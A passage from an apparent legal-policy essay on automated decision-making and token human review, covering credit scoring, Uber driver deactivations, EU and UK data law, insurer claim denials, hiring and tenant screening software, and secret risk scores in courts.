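On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case reported that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Rijo observes that the judgment brought credit bureaus as well as lenders within Article 22.

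A bureau in that position must itself qualify for one of the exceptions. If it relies on a contract or consent, it also has to let people contest the score and have a human review it. This puts the duty on the company that can correct the error. A mistake in a bureau's records can affect applications to every lender that buys the score, so correcting it there does more good than arguing with one bank.

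The test's weakness is that a bureau's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses everyone below a cut-off, while the other reads payslips and lends to many people with low scores. The score counts as a decision at the first bank and probably not at the second, although the bureau did the same work for both. To know its legal position, the bureau has to find out how each bank uses the score, perhaps by requiring the banks to report it.

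A decision that agrees with a score was not necessarily based on it. In Dane County, judges who had not seen the bail score still made the decision it recommended in about 70% of cases. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison in Virginia would be more informative, because it shows how much crossing the score's threshold changes the outcome for nearly identical people. There, crossing it changed the chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points, which is little evidence that judges relied heavily on the score. At a bank that accepts everyone above its cut-off and refuses everyone below, the chance of acceptance would change by 100 percentage points.

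Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other uses of credit scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

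### Uber's deactivated drivers

The SCHUFA judgment widened the meaning of "decision". The disputes between Uber and its drivers were mainly about the meaning of "solely", and they reached two Dutch institutions by separate routes.

Uber's systems flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated their accounts. The drivers went to court, arguing that software had made the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. In related cases, the court ordered Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, to give drivers personal data and meaningful information about some of the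 companies' automated systems.

It mattered that Uber had to prove its reviewers' role, because the company can produce its records, while a driver who has lost access to an app cannot see whether anyone there read the file.

The other case started in France. In 2020 a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and 171 drivers eventually joined the complaint. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, posted its summary on 8 October as *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

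The Dutch authority found that Uber's software had temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Low customer ratings could also lead to temporary deactivation, or to permanent deactivation if they persisted. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these deactivations counted as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and that they significantly affected drivers because a blocked driver earns nothing through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions, but says Uber has since stopped both violations.

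Uber gives a different account, which Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. Its systems suspended some drivers for apparently taking needless detours or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated such accounts without human review. It also denies ever automating a permanent deactivation for low ratings. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

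Uber's records should show whether a person approved the permanent deactivations. The temporary ones raise a harder legal question: how long must someone go without income before the effect is significant? A day might matter much more to a driver whose rent is due than to one with savings. The figure of 126 covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell how many people the system harmed.

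European regulators base a fine on the company's worldwide turnover and may go up to 4% of it, so the number of victims did not determine the size of Uber's fine. PPC Land calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision. It is also contesting fines of €10 million and €290 million that arose from the same French complaint. By May 2026, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced.

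The drivers receive nothing from a fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

The 2023 ruling is a more useful precedent against nominal reviewers than the fine, though the fine attracted more attention. The regulator found no human involvement, so its case is fairly simple if that finding survives the appeal. In the court case, the company said it had reviewers, and the court examined what they could actually do.

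### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful

Other authorities have set out tests similar to the Amsterdam court's. The Dutch data protection authority argued, in a draft it opened for consultation in March 2025, that reviewers need real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. California's rules on automated decisions, which Rijo reports will apply from January 2027, test whether the reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

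These tests would exclude a clerk who sees only a score and an "approve" button. They would probably also exclude a reviewer who can see the full file but has only a few seconds to read it, since nobody can consider other information in that time.

They do not require evidence that review reduces errors. The reviewer in the earlier example of 10,000 outputs could have had full information and complete authority. The law would then count that reviewer's involvement as meaningful, and the people affected would lose the protections for automated decisions even though the review had made the results worse.

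### Proposed changes in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change mainly affects the exception for contracts. At present, the fact that a human could have made the decision just as effectively can count against a company's claim that automation was necessary. Under the proposal, that fact would not stop the company from using software alone.

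Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied this text to the case of the four drivers. Turki reports that they concluded it would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

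Member states have resisted the proposal to weaken Article 22. Their first compromise draft dropped it, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that a second draft, from April 2026, keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. But a recital, a passage that guides interpretation, adds that automation can be necessary for a contract even if it is not the only way to make the decision. This would formally keep the rule but give companies much of what the Commission had offered them on contracts. Uber could still have argued that its software was necessary, but it would have owed drivers a human reviewer and a hearing if they asked.

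The European Parliament also seems reluctant to weaken the rule. A joint committee draft from June largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and final negotiations can begin once Parliament agrees its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026). Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November, so Article 22 has not changed.

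### The British version

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, although the law still restricts the use of sensitive data.

| Version | May software decide alone? | Does it matter that a human could have decided? |
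|---|---|---|
| EU law now | Only under the contract, law or consent exception | It can count against the contract exception |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Yes, under listed conditions | No |
| Member states' draft, April 2026 | Only under limited exceptions | It would not rule out the contract exception |
| UK law since February 2026 | Yes, with safeguards, but with limits on sensitive data | Generally not |

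The safeguards in Article 22C entitle people to be told about the decision, to put their side of the case, to have a human step in and to challenge the result. But these rights apply only if no human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Article 22A requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the government can change which decisions are covered without a new act of Parliament.

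British organisations have somewhat less to gain from a nominal reviewer than EU ones. In the EU, a reviewer whom the courts accept can make an otherwise illegal system legal. In Britain the system is usually legal anyway, so the reviewer only frees the organisation from having to provide the safeguards. The new law may therefore reduce the pretence of human review, but it does so by allowing more automation.

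People whose cases fall outside Article 22C must look for protection elsewhere. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It warned that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress.

### Whether officials must check the software they rely on

*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that English law already has a rule that could fill part of this gap. The rule comes from a 1970s dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had planned to replace its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability, with comprehensive schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Some teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education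 secretary considered the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run an acceptable selection without them.

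Huq applies the same reasoning to an official who relies on a risk score. The authority should find out the facts of the case, whether the system is suitable for the decision, and how reliable the system is. The more heavily the authority relies on the system, the more it should find out. Adding a clerk would not remove this duty, because it would apply whether or not a human was meaningfully involved.

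But courts rarely intervene. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, the High Court held that it is mainly up to an authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible.

Paul Craig, who wrote a widely used textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where the technology threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because if an authority relies substantially on a system's recommendation, information about the system's reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational. Huq also cites a 2019 Court of Appeal ruling that the wider an authority's discretion, the more it needs the relevant information.

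Huq's argument would look strong if a case like that of the Dutch student-grant agency came before an English court. The agency used a risk profile for more than a decade without ever evaluating it, so it would have struggled to show that it had made any reasonable inquiry. An authority that had read a favourable report from its supplier would be harder to challenge. Testing the software on local cases would have been wiser, but under *Plantagenet Alliance* the existence of a wiser course does not by itself prove a breach.

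The duty helps claimants even less when an authority knows that its system is bad. Detroit's police chief, for example, knew how often facial recognition was wrong. A claimant facing such an authority would have to argue that using the system was itself irrational or broke some other law. Winning on *Tameside* may also change little, since an authority can make the missing inquiries and reach the same decision again.

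Huq's argument is therefore most useful against authorities that have never tested their systems, which include many of the agencies in earlier sections. Courts would need something closer to Craig's standard to deal with authorities that test badly or ignore the results.

### A wider definition or wider duties

Lawmakers have two main ways to preserve protections when a person reviews a decision in name only. They can count more decisions as automated, or they can extend duties to decisions that software merely assists.

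The EU has mostly taken the first course, through SCHUFA and the rule against token review. This approach gives people existing rights that they can use against companies as well as governments, and that regulators can enforce with large fines. But organisations still benefit from staying just outside the definition. They may create signs of human involvement, such as by expecting each reviewer to overturn a few results a week, which could easily add errors.

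A very wide definition of an automated decision would also restrict useful tools. If European law counted every influential score as one, a programme like Northampton County's, which seems to have protected children, would be prohibited unless an exception applied.

Duties on assisted decisions would let such a programme continue, provided that somebody had tested the score. They would also remove much of the reason to hire a nominal reviewer, because the woman who lost her housing benefit could learn about the score and contest the result whether or not a clerk had approved it. But nearly every official decision now involves some software, and agencies cannot investigate all of it in depth. Huq's proposal to match the depth of the inquiry to how heavily officials rely on the software is a sensible limit. People would still argue about how much an official relied on a score, but the answer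 would affect how much checking the agency owed, and the claimant would not lose every protection if the answer was wrong.

For rights to information and correction, the second course therefore looks better. The prohibition is still worth keeping for decisions as serious as ending someone's income, where waiting for a person to look first is a minor drawback. But *Tameside* is not enough to support the second course, because its duty binds only public authorities. A private bank or employer can rely on a score it has never tested without breaching that duty, and extending the duty to them would take legislation.

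## How companies use scores on patients, workers, borrowers and tenants

In most of the United States, a private company can turn away a customer or dismiss an employee without giving a reason, because constitutional due process binds only government. Someone who wants a company to explain a score therefore needs a narrower legal ground, such as a promise in a contract, a discrimination law or the rules of a particular industry.

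Companies can also write contracts that keep disputes out of court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private decision-maker, usually one complainant at a time, so people with the same complaint cannot join together and often never hear of each other. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, estimated in 2018 that such clauses covered more than half of non-union private-sector workers.

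Trade secrecy is a further obstacle. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law review article first published in 2019, argues that intellectual property law can stop people from enforcing their civil rights, because companies treat their algorithms as property and resist disclosing them. Legislators seemed unwilling to act at the time, so Katyal looked for accountability within companies, through codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. Some states have since passed laws.

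Competition sometimes protects people where the law does not. A borrower refused by one bank can try another, as long as the second bank does not buy the same score. But a patient whose insurer is about to stop paying for a nursing home can hardly find a better insurer in time.

### Two ways to deny a medical claim

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance that the federal government funds mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients and estimates how long he or she will need in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients and the families of patients who have died sued in 2023. They describe the process like this:

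1. **Prediction.** The software estimates a discharge date.
2. **Denial.** Around that date, the company notifies the patient that payment will end.
3. **Sign-off.** A physician formally makes the decision, but the company presses staff to keep stays close to the prediction.
4. **Appeal.** The patient can appeal, but may have to leave or pay the facility while the appeal continues.

The first named plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family alleges that UnitedHealth stopped paying after 19 days of therapy and that they spent about US$150,000 on his care before he died. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care.

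The plaintiffs also allege their best-known figures, that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed and that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Even if both figures are correct, they do not show that 90% of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If 100,000 members were denied, about 200 would appeal and about 180 would win, but nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

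Reversals are also common at other insurers. KFF, a health policy research group, found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals. A high reversal rate is therefore weak evidence against any one program, though it is a reason to worry about the whole industry.

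Senate investigators found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account better, but UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth and its software together, so new staff and new targets could have contributed as well as the predictions.

The court will probably not decide how accurate nH Predict is. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) explains that federal Medicare law displaced several of the plaintiffs' claims. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that made no such promise might have had the whole case dismissed.

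That basis also determined what the plaintiffs could see. In September 2025 the court refused UnitedHealth's request to begin with only the named plaintiffs' cases. In March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, the savings the company expected, staff incentives and the work of its internal AI review board. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program, because these have no bearing on whether a physician made the decision. The plaintiffs may be able to prove the company broke its promise without anyone testing the model.

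UnitedHealth also argued in a *Joint Status Report* (2025) that Medicare law displaces all the claims, that the patients had not finished the compulsory appeals and that they had sued the wrong company. By August 2026 the two sides were arguing about damages. According to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), one measure is the extra amount that members paid for insurance that did not provide what was promised. UnitedHealth wanted to add the defence that customers cannot challenge rates filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 14 September for the plaintiffs' expert evidence for a class action, so nearly three years after the lawsuit began, the court had not yet considered whether other patients could join.

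Cigna's PxDx system, which ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023, used a rule instead of a prediction. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses for which it considered each test or procedure acceptable. If a doctor billed for a test and the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial, and one of Cigna's doctors signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read the patient's file.

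Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology that speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody goes without care because the review takes place after treatment. With nH Predict, by contrast, a denial can end a patient's stay. But a PxDx denial can still leave the patient with the bill, and Cigna's staff had expected only about 5% of people to appeal. Patients sued, arguing that their plans required a medical director to judge what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue.

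Both lawsuits depend on what the insurer had promised, but regulators have since imposed duties that apply regardless of any promise. Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, so they cannot end coverage based on a predicted length of stay alone. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to consider the patient's medical history before an insurer refuses care as unnecessary. A clinician who signed a refusal after 1.2 seconds would not meet that requirement, but an outsider would need the insurer's time records to know how long the review took.

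### Suing the supplier of hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. The companies rejected him every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers.

American law prohibits intentional discrimination and, in many cases, disparate impact, where a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group even if nobody intended it. These duties fall on employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. But Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, defines "employer" to include "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She reasoned that the software did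 more than apply employers' criteria "in a rote way", because it recommended some candidates and rejected others (Chang 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*).

An agent normally works under someone's control, which is hard to show here because employers cannot see Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results or overrule a rejection. This argument is somewhat artificial, since an employer who cannot see why the software rejected someone has little basis for overruling it. But if the right to control were not enough, a supplier could avoid liability by showing its customers less.

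Chang would extend liability to suppliers whose scores carry weight in a decision, because they take part in it, but not to those that only provide a tool, such as a database for storing applications. This resembles the EU court's test for SCHUFA, which depends on how strongly a lender draws on a score.

Suing the supplier can also reveal a pattern that no single employer's records would show. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from people under 40 and 100 from older people, and the software recommends 20 of the younger applicants and 14 of the older ones. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the same thing happened at 100 employers, the software would have recommended 2,000 of 10,000 younger applicants and 1,400 of 10,000 older ones, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. But Workday's customers may use its tools in different ways, which would make the combined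 figures harder to interpret.

In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who can join the age discrimination claim. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, and Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) puts the number of people who could join in the millions. The ruling was preliminary, and no court has found that the software discriminates.

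In January 2026 Workday challenged the age claim, arguing that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants only from intentional discrimination. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reports, though neither covers California. The charitable arm of AARP, an organisation for older Americans, opposed Workday's argument in February, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* (2026). Judge Lin rejected the argument, and by late March Workday was asking for permission to appeal immediately. If a higher court agrees with Workday, the largest part of the case could fail regardless of how the software treats older people.

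Private lawsuits matter more because federal agencies have reduced their role. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down its guidance on AI in hiring, and that April an executive order told agencies to give low priority to disparate impact enforcement. Chang points out that neither changed Title VII, so applicants can still sue under it.

### A tenant score that left out the rent subsidy

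Landlords also buy scores on prospective tenants. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have paid most of her rent. She had a good reference from a landlord she had rented from for about 17 years. SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company, gave her a score of 324 and recommended declining her application. The company managing the building told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

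The landlord wanted to know whether Louis would pay her rent. According to her lawsuit, the score relied heavily on credit history, including debts unrelated to rent, and did not account for the voucher, so it overstated the risk for people whose rent the government largely pays. The plaintiffs argued that this disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic applicants, who are more likely to have vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores.

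SafeRent responded that it was not a landlord and did not decide who got a flat, but in 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims continue. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about US$2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed that for five years it would leave its score out of reports on applicants with vouchers and have a third party acceptable to the plaintiffs validate any new score for these applicants.

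That second part changed the treatment of applicants who had never complained, which an appeal by Louis could not have done. But a settlement sets no precedent, and the plaintiffs never had to prove their account of the score in court.

### Fifty years of credit disputes

American lenders have worked under stricter rules since the 1970s. A lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons, and saying that the applicant fell short of the required score is not specific enough. If a credit report contributed, the lender must also disclose the score it used and name the bureau that supplied the report. The applicant can then see the file for free and dispute its contents. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete anything it cannot verify.

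This is the longest test of whether notice, access and correction make a score accountable. The best evidence on the results comes from the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, which published a study in 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people go through their credit reports and dispute any errors that might matter:

| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed at least one error | 262 | 26% |
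| A bureau changed the report | 206 | 21% |
| The credit score changed | 129 | 13% |
| The score moved to a better risk category | 52 | 5% |

Nearly four out of five people who disputed something in their reports got the reports changed, so the procedure can correct many errors. But these people had help that most borrowers lack. In a 2015 follow-up, the commission contacted 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Almost 70% of them still believed that their reports contained errors, and half of those planned to give up their disputes.

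Results also depend on how willing the credit bureaus are to grant relief. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, passes complaints on to the three largest credit bureaus. They reported granting relief in nearly 25% of these cases in 2019 but in less than 2% in 2021, although the law had not changed much. Some of the drop may reflect bulk complaints from credit repair firms, which the bureaus often set aside.

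Even a perfect dispute system would correct only factual errors. If Louis's debts were recorded accurately, disputing them would have achieved nothing, because she objected to how the score used them. Finding that kind of fault requires examining the model, which a refused applicant cannot do.

### New rules in Colorado and California

Colorado is extending much of the credit regime to other private decisions. In May 2026 it replaced a broader 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law imposes duties when software "materially influences" an important decision, even if a human makes it. European and British rules on automated decisions mostly leave out such assisted decisions. California's privacy regulations stay closer to the European approach, but the state has also passed a separate law on dismissals, SB 947.

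| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California privacy regulations | California, SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Decisions covered | Jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care, essential public services | Jobs, housing, education, lending, health care | Disciplining and dismissing employees |
| Role of the software | Affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor | Decides without meaningful human involvement | The employer relies on it primarily; relying on it solely is illegal |
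| What the person can get | Notice, correction of facts, human review if commercially reasonable | Notice, information about the output, an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | Notice of the software's role and a description of their own data |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Privacy agency and attorney general | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |

Colorado companies must explain the software's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone. Reviewers need training, access to the main evidence and the authority to change the result, and they must not simply accept the software's output. Suppliers must tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses and known limitations. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the law divides fault between the supplier and the company using the system in discrimination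 cases, which should make it harder for each to blame the other.

The law has large exceptions, though. As with credit, people can correct facts but not predictions or scores. Companies can withhold trade secrets if they admit to doing so. The law also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not help drivers like those Uber's software suspended for suspected fraud. It gives people no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court.

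California's privacy regulations apply only to businesses above certain sizes, and a company can avoid them by having a qualified employee really consider each decision. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) contrasts these regulations with Colorado's, which cover even small organisations and non-profits.

SB 947 is a narrower successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, objecting that it required notices for "even the most innocuous tools". The June version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), still covered independent contractors and required a human to investigate independently. Uber and Lyft were among its opponents. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers only employees and requires a human to "corroborate" the decision, if necessary with the same data that produced the output.

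That last change matters a good deal. The committee described a company whose camera system lowered delivery drivers' scores when other cars cut them off. A manager who checks the camera's record of sudden braking will confirm that the van braked suddenly, but will learn why only by watching the video or asking the driver. The law still helps workers in court, because once an enforcer shows that the employer used software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules.

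### Employers' and insurers' objections

Business groups object first to the cost. In California they told the committee that SB 947 would burden even small companies, cover low-risk uses and lead to expensive lawsuits over any misstep. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks Colorado for at least a year between the final rules and the compliance date, and complains that the state has not estimated the costs. The objection about timing is fair, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin, to adopt the rules, and has offered only an informal assurance that enforcement will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, want stronger rules.

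Human review looks affordable for serious decisions. If Cigna's doctors had spent two minutes on each of those 300,000 claims, they would have needed 10,000 hours. At, say, US$150 an hour, that is US$5 a claim, which is a lot for a cheap blood test but trivial for a month in a nursing home or the loss of a job. The penalty under SB 947 is also modest, at US$500 per violation, although courts can add damages. Colorado's promise of human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" is more worrying, because a company that automated its decisions to save money could argue that any review is too expensive.

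Employers have a stronger objection about accuracy. They argue that software can reduce human bias, and that forcing managers to second-guess it may make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer, and managers who overruled its recommendations more often hired people who left sooner. This is evidence that a manager's judgement can make hiring worse, though the study measured how long people stayed, not whether the test was fair to every group.

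Supporters of regulation can reply that those companies had a test that worked, and many others may not. The journalist Hilke Schellmann repeatedly got high scores from one hiring tool by answering its questions in German, reading aloud from an irrelevant Wikipedia entry. Human review is a poor remedy for a tool like that, and may not be necessary for every applicant when the tool is good. California's privacy regulations come closest to reflecting this. They waive the opt-out and appeal for some hiring tools if the tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate, which gives employers a reason to check whether their tools meet those conditions.

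## Contractors, secrecy and supplier liability in public decisions

A public agency that buys a scoring system keeps its duties to the people it scores. For example, it may still have to give a claimant reasons for a decision. But the supplier may be the only one who knows them, and the supplier usually has no direct duty to the claimant.

### What an agency gives up when it buys

If the agency that stopped the woman's housing benefit had bought its fraud-scoring software, control would have passed to the supplier in stages, several of them before the software scored her claim.

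| Stage | How the supplier gains control | What the agency can no longer explain or change |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agency asks for "fraud detection", and the supplier decides what counts as fraud | Why the model treats late forms as a warning sign |
| Tender | Bidders present accuracy figures from other places | How often the model is wrong about local claimants |
| Contract | The licence keeps the model's workings secret | What raised this claimant's score |
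| Updates | The supplier changes the model for all its customers | Why the same facts gave a lower score last month |
| Data access | The supplier keeps the records of past scores | Whether the errors fall mainly on one group |
| Dependence | The staff who ran the old process leave | Almost anything, if the supplier refuses |

A supplier can replace the legal test while specifying the software, without anyone noticing. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, give the example of a programme that pays for care if it is a "medical necessity". They argue that the factors in the software should not become the only way to prove necessity, so a patient must be able to raise others. They add that agencies find it hard to hire people with the expertise to buy and run such systems.

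A system that an agency buys for one purpose can also be used for another. Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS in 2012 to help its own officers supervise and treat offenders. The scores then reached judges in pre-sentence reports, although the department warned in those reports that the scores were not meant to decide who goes to prison. By 2016 the state had not completed a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending in Wisconsin.

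### Two courts and two secret scores

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Northpointe's COMPAS software rated him high-risk on all three of its scales, and the judge mentioned this when refusing probation. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company treated its method as a trade secret.

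The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) rejected the argument. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his history and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. It ruled that in future cases judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that the score may not settle whether a person can safely be supervised in the community. Reports must warn judges about the secrecy, the possible racial bias and the missing Wisconsin study, and explain that the score identifies high-risk groups rather than individuals.

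Checking the answers is a limited safeguard. Loomis could have found a wrong number of arrests, but not a mistake in how the software weighed them. The court faced the same difficulty. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, but the court still concluded that using gender made the score more accurate. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

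A federal court in Texas took a stricter view the following year. Houston's school district rated many of its teachers partly on a score from the software company SAS. The score compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

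*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how little anyone outside SAS could check the teacher scores it produced. SAS kept its code from both the district and the teachers, and the district never verified the scores. An expert for the teachers had far more access than a teacher would get and still could not reproduce them. The district would not promptly correct even a known mistake, because it would have had to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could have changed every other teacher's score.

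Small errors could change a teacher's rating. The software divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and put anyone below −2 in the lowest category. A teacher who scored −2.01 was therefore rated lower than one who scored −1.99, although the difference is not meaningful.

The judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after a drug test. The controllers won because their urine samples had been destroyed and could not be retested. Houston's teachers could not recheck the evidence against them either, and Smith allowed their due process claim to continue. He rejected their argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district then settled. According to the teachers' union AFT, it agreed to restrict its use of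 such scores and to pay US$237,000 towards legal costs.

The outcomes differed mainly because the scores mattered more in Houston than in Loomis's case. The trial judge said that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, whereas Houston had made low scores an official reason for not renewing a contract. Houston argued that the score was only one factor, but Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore it. The teachers could also check less, because their scores depended on the results of students across the state, while Loomis could see the facts about himself. Finally, Loomis wanted a new sentence, so he had to show that the score had wrongly affected the old one. The teachers wanted to stop the district from using the scores in future, so they only had to show a realistic threat to their jobs.

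Neither court made the supplier reveal anything. Smith thought the right remedy was to overturn the agency's policy and leave the trade secret intact. That remedy is fair to both sides, because SAS keeps its code secret and the district can choose another way to rate teachers. The remedy is harder to apply in criminal trials, where Katyal finds that courts often refuse to let defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them.

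Agencies can also use *Loomis* to avoid the Houston result. An official can say that the score was one factor among many and that the decision would have been the same without it, and the affected person can hardly disprove this. Houston's teachers could answer that claim only because the district had put its targets in writing.

### Medicare contractors who earn money from refusals

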